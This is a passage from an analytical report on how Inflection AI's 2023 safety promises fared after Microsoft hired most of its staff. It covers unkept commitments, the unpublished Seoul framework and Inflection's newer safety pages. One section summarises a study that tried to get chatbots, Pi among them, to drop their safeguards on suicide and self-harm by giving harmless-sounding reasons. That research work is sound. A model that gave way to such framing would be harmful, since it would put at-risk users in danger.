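On 19 March 2024, less than five months after the October response, Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and some of their colleagues. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated and concluded that Microsoft had taken almost all of Inflection's team. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) also describes the contracts behind the move. Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property and for a promise from Inflection and its shareholders not to bring claims over the recruitment. It also increased Inflection's existing line of credit and agreed that some of the departed staff would give Inflection ad hoc technical help for a transition period.

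The published decision does not give the sums involved. MSPoweruser's *UK's CMA greenlights Microsoft's hire of Inflection top AI minds* put the deal at $650 million. Mascarenhas and Holmes reported in *Microsoft-backed Inflection Arranges Unusual Payout for Startup's Investors* that Inflection had told its investors they would get all their money back.

The regulator treated the deal as a merger even though Microsoft had not bought the company. It reasoned that AI technology goes out of date quickly without constant development, so the team that develops a model or chatbot is the core of the business. The same reasoning applies to safety, because most of the practices Inflection had described in October were done by people, such as reviewing a model before launch or answering an alert at night. Inflection still existed, but nearly everyone who had carried out those practices now worked for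 Microsoft. Microsoft had published its own summit policy, but the promises about Pi remained with Inflection.

Inflection AI's *The new Inflection* (2024), published on the day of the deal, told users that Pi would not change immediately and that the company's privacy and data policies "remain in place and unchanged". It gave no such assurance about safety, did not mention the October response or the safety team, and did not explain who would now review new models or take the on-call shifts. The omission may only reflect what users were asking about, since those worried about Microsoft reading their conversations had obvious reason to want the privacy assurance.

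### Business customers, then consumers again

Sean White replaced Suleyman as chief executive, and Hoffman stayed on the board. Inflection would focus on tailoring its models for businesses. White hired new leaders, including Vibhu Mittal as chief technology officer. *Little by Little, a Little Becomes a Lot* (Mittal, 2025) described the task as taking the existing technology, building a new team and extending the work for business customers.

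In August 2024 Inflection limited free use of its chatbot, Pi. Axios' *Inflection caps its Pi chatbot amid enterprise pivot* reported that until very recently the company had considered phasing out the consumer version entirely. White told Axios that the cap would save computing power and would affect people who sent many messages a minute for hours at a time. People who talk to a companion chatbot for hours are also the most likely to depend on it too much, so the cap may also have had some protective effect. Inflection also let users export their conversation history, which made it easier for them to leave.

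White said that the company had employed 50 to 70 people at the start of the year and was approaching that size again by August. Whoever ran the safety practices that summer therefore worked in a smaller company than the one that had promised those practices, and most of the staff were probably new.

In Tech Brew's *Inflection's CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025), White said that some business customers, especially in regulated industries, needed their data never to leave their own systems. Inflection offered to run its models on their premises. The October response relied on staff who could see suspicious activity on Inflection's platform and block the users responsible. If a wealth manager runs the model on a private network, Inflection presumably sees none of those conversations, and the customer has to do any monitoring. Inflection had written its misuse policy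 for a single public chatbot and would need a different one for this business.

White also withdrew Inflection from competition to build the most powerful models. He told Tech Brew that the company would not compete with developers building systems of 500,000 or a million processors, and that racing towards artificial general intelligence was "a distraction for us". He had already said in other interviews that next-generation frontier models were no longer its focus. This weakens the case for capability thresholds, which the October response lacked, because a company that stays well behind the frontier is less likely to be the first to build something dangerous. There is still some case for them, because White said that Inflection was still producing models with more parameters than its previous ones, and in October 2023 the company had promised to check safety at each increase in scale.

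In July 2026 Inflection turned back towards consumers with Pi Journeys, a version of its chatbot for people going through changes such as becoming a parent, caring for a relative or growing old (Inflection AI, 2026). It remembers more about its users and takes their contacts and relationships into account. The company described its technology as "custom fine-tuned models" but did not say who had trained the underlying models. This matters for a safety policy because a company that adapts someone else's model depends on the original developer for much of the testing and has less control over the training data.

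### What happened to each promise

The best evidence on whether Inflection kept its promises comes from the reviewers who scored the White House commitments, because they searched hundreds of company documents up to the end of 2024. The table compares the promises in Inflection AI's *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023) with the reviewers' findings and what Inflection has published since.

| Promise | Deadline | Outcome |
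|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | End of 2023 | Probably not kept |
| Technical safety paper | None given | No public trace |
| Research on the psychology of personal AI | Around the start of 2024 | No public trace |
| Safety documentation for Inflection-2 and Inflection-2.5 | On release | No public trace |
| Safety documentation for Inflection 3.0 | On release | No public trace |

The lack of a public record does not prove that Inflection failed to carry out a practice. Companies often remove old documents from their websites, as the reviewers warned, and Inflection could have given a safety report to business customers or a government without publishing it.

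The verdict on the bug bounty is harsher because a public bounty only works if researchers can find it. The reviewers gave Inflection credit for a bounty, but the only one they cited was the closed pilot from the October response. Even so, Inflection may have opened the programme to the public in December 2023 and closed it after the Microsoft deal. Jones's test of the reporting channels showed that outsiders had some way to report flaws in early 2024, but the company had promised more than a working contact address.

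In October 2023 Inflection called the technical safety paper its "next milestone" and had almost five months to publish it before most of the staff left. The reviewers found no published safety evaluations from the company, which suggests the paper had not appeared by the end of 2024.

Inflection promised psychological research in 2023, but the related work it has published came two and a half years late and covers a different subject. Alongside Pi Journeys, it launched Inflection AI Labs, which is to publish "ongoing research and technical papers", and released a first report on how consumers use AI. The findings it announced are market research, for example that people use about two AI tools a day and that some would like a chatbot to act as a coach or suggest recipes. None concerns dependence, persuasion or the effects of confiding in a chatbot for years, although risks of that kind were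 the reason for the promised research.

The evidence on model documentation is uneven. For Inflection 3.0, the flagship model at the end of 2024, the reviewers found example prompts and responses that showed what the model could do. For its limitations, they had to rely on the October 2023 response, which predated the model. They did not assess Inflection-2 or Inflection-2.5 separately, so either model could have had a short safety note that their results don't mention.

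Inflection also said it would keep working towards an international panel on AI safety and common rules for bug bounties. Those promises are harder to judge, because a company can pursue them in meetings that leave no record. Inflection belonged to two groups that could host such work, the Partnership on AI and the safety working group of MLCommons, an industry body that develops AI benchmarks. The reviewers found no evidence of what it had contributed to the MLCommons group.

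It is hard to blame all this on Microsoft, because the deadlines for the bug bounty and the psychological research both passed while Suleyman and the original staff were still there. Inflection-2.5 was also out by the day of the deal, since the company announced then that it would offer the model on Microsoft's cloud service. Only the documentation for Inflection 3.0 was clearly the new team's responsibility. Negotiations with Microsoft may have distracted the company over the winter, but the regulator's published decision omits the date they began.

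The departures probably made it less likely that anyone would finish the overdue work. A new chief executive with a new business plan had little reason to commission a safety paper the previous management had promised. The new management could easily have explained where things stood in July 2024, when MIT Technology Review asked about the White House commitments, but it did not answer.

### A new promise at Seoul

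Inflection made one significant safety promise after the deal, when it and fifteen other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it would evaluate its models for severe risks and manage those risks. White had been in charge for two months by then, so the new management made this promise itself rather than inheriting it from people who had left.

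METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tracks which companies have published safety frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Inflection, along with Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, among six companies that had agreed to the commitments but not yet published a framework. The December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) names the twelve companies that had published one, and Inflection is not among them. Its absence is stronger evidence than a failed search for an old web page, because METR looks for this kind of document and has a list of companies to check. As of December 2025, Inflection had not kept its promise to publish a framework.

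The October response did not describe the capability levels that would call for stronger safeguards, or give conditions for halting development. A framework would have filled this gap, the largest in the response. METR found that nine of the twelve published frameworks describe such levels, and eight give conditions for halting.

Inflection had left the frontier, and a chatbot company with modest models has few severe risks to manage. That is a reasonable argument for a short framework but a weak one for publishing nothing. Inflection could have written a page explaining that its models fell below the relevant thresholds and what it would do if that changed. METR even offers a sample framework for "pre-frontier" developers. IBM, another signatory that has not published a framework, at least summarised its existing practices. Inflection also signed after announcing its turn to business customers,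 when it knew roughly what kind of company it would be.

### Pi in a test on suicide and self-harm

The best independent evidence that Pi was safe in practice is *For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!* (Schoene and Canca, 2025), which tested whether users could get chatbots to drop their safeguards in conversations about suicide and self-harm. The study covered Pi, Perplexity, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the paid and free versions of ChatGPT-4o. Pi was the only system that responded to both test cases, one on self-harm and one on suicide, with nothing but contacts and resources for getting help.

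This is a good result on an important subject for Pi. Inflection said it had involved mental health professionals in its 2023 testing, but until the Northeastern study there was little outside evidence on how well Pi handled sensitive conversations. The researchers also tested whether a chatbot that first refused a dangerous request would give way when the user offered a harmless-sounding reason.

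But two test cases are very few, because a chatbot's answers vary from one conversation to the next and a different line of argument might have worked on Pi. Two of the six systems were versions of the same product, so Pi was in effect compared with four competitors. The test did not cover whether Pi encourages people to rely on it, which was closer to Gray's objection in 2023.

In *AI Safety*, a post about the study, White credited Pi's result to four design choices. Pi treats each message as part of a longer conversation, so it can connect an earlier mention of suicidal thoughts with a later question that would look innocent by itself. When a conversation becomes sensitive, the system switches to a different set of safeguards. Inflection also has Pi make clear that it is a machine, and trains it not to put pleasing the user ahead of safety. These are plausible explanations, and the first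 would help against users who reveal their purpose gradually. But Schoene and Canca tested only Pi's outward behavior, so their result cannot show which of the four made the difference.

It is also unclear whether Pi's careful behaviour in the test came from the original team's data, newer safeguards or both. By 2025 Inflection had new leaders and mostly new staff, and the system had changed since 2023. But the company had kept its technology, because Microsoft's licence was non-exclusive. White told Tech Brew that Pi's conversational style drew on a unique dataset that had taken two years to create, and much of that work must have happened under the original team. The study is therefore evidence that Pi was unusually cautious in 2025, but only weak evidence that the practices described in October 2023 had continued without a break.

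Pi's lead on this subject has probably shrunk. Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds* describes a later and much larger study, in which Schoene and Canca held hundreds of conversations with eight popular chatbots about 16 conditions. Most models now resisted repeated attempts to get round their safeguards on suicide and self-harm. Many did badly on other subjects, such as eating disorders and drug use, and the latest versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each failed 81 per cent of the time on sensitive mental health questions. The article gives no result for Pi. A test of Pi on postnatal depression, one of the 16 conditions, would be especially useful because Inflection now markets Pi to new parents and carers.

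### The safety pages of 2025 and 2026

The UK government still lists the October response on the page that collects the seven policies, and AGORA keeps an unofficial plain-text copy. Inflection's newer safety documents do not refer to the response. Three of them are dated 22 December 2025, which suggests that the company wrote or revised them together to meet new legal requirements.

The crisis protocol is the most specific. Inflection AI cites the section of California's Business and Professions Code on companion chatbots and describes what Pi does when it detects signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm. Pi acknowledges the user's distress, encourages them to seek support and gives local crisis contacts through an outside service called Throughline. It may also interrupt or pause the conversation. Inflection says it runs its own safety benchmarks on these behaviours, but does not publish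 the scores. It also says that Pi is only for adults and that it states this in app stores and on the platform, though the protocol does not describe any age check.

Inflection AI's *Transparency & Content Moderation Policy* partly overlaps with the October 2023 passage on misuse. Automated systems look for rule-breaking content, and the Pi support team may review what users report, suspend accounts and reconsider its decisions on appeal. A safety team still exists and refines the company's policies and tools, but the power to block people, which belonged to that team in 2023, now appears to rest with the support staff. The policy does not mention round-the-clock monitoring, on-call safety experts or anyone's power to veto a launch, though Inflection may have kept these practices without describing them.

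Inflection AI has since disclosed more about its training data. In its notice on how it trains its models, the company describes using public web pages, licensed datasets and synthetic data that it generates. A third party flags sensitive or inappropriate web addresses, and Inflection excludes the flagged material from pre-training. The company also says that it evaluates potential risks before it starts developing a new language model. This is closer to what the UK government recommended in Emerging Processes than anything in the October response, which placed the decisive check just before launch. However, the standards the company names are privacy, fairness and transparency, and it does not mention whether a new model might help someone build a weapon.

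Inflection AI's *Privacy Policy*, updated in August 2026, allows the company to infer a user's emotional state from what they write or say and, with permission, to draw on their contacts, emails and calendars. Inflection trains its models on users' conversations unless they opt out, and users can separately stop it from inferring emotions from their voices. These powers make the missing psychological research more important than in 2023. A chatbot that can detect when someone is sad and identify their friends could be more helpful than the original Pi, but it would also be better placed to influence them or become hard to give up.

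Inflection's 2023 promises were voluntary, and it could drop them with no consequence beyond some embarrassment. California's law makes the crisis protocol a legal duty, which binds the company whoever runs it and would still apply after another mass departure like the one in 2024. The duty is narrow, though, and the protocol that meets it covers suicide and self-harm but not the slower kinds of harm that an AI companion might do.

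Inflection probably has no comparable duty covering the frontier risks that prompted the UK government's original request. A separate California law, Senate Bill 53, requires a "large frontier developer" to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it. Inflection is unlikely to count as one because it no longer competes to build the largest models. Its only public statements on those risks are still its October response and the promise it made in Seoul, which it has not fulfilled.
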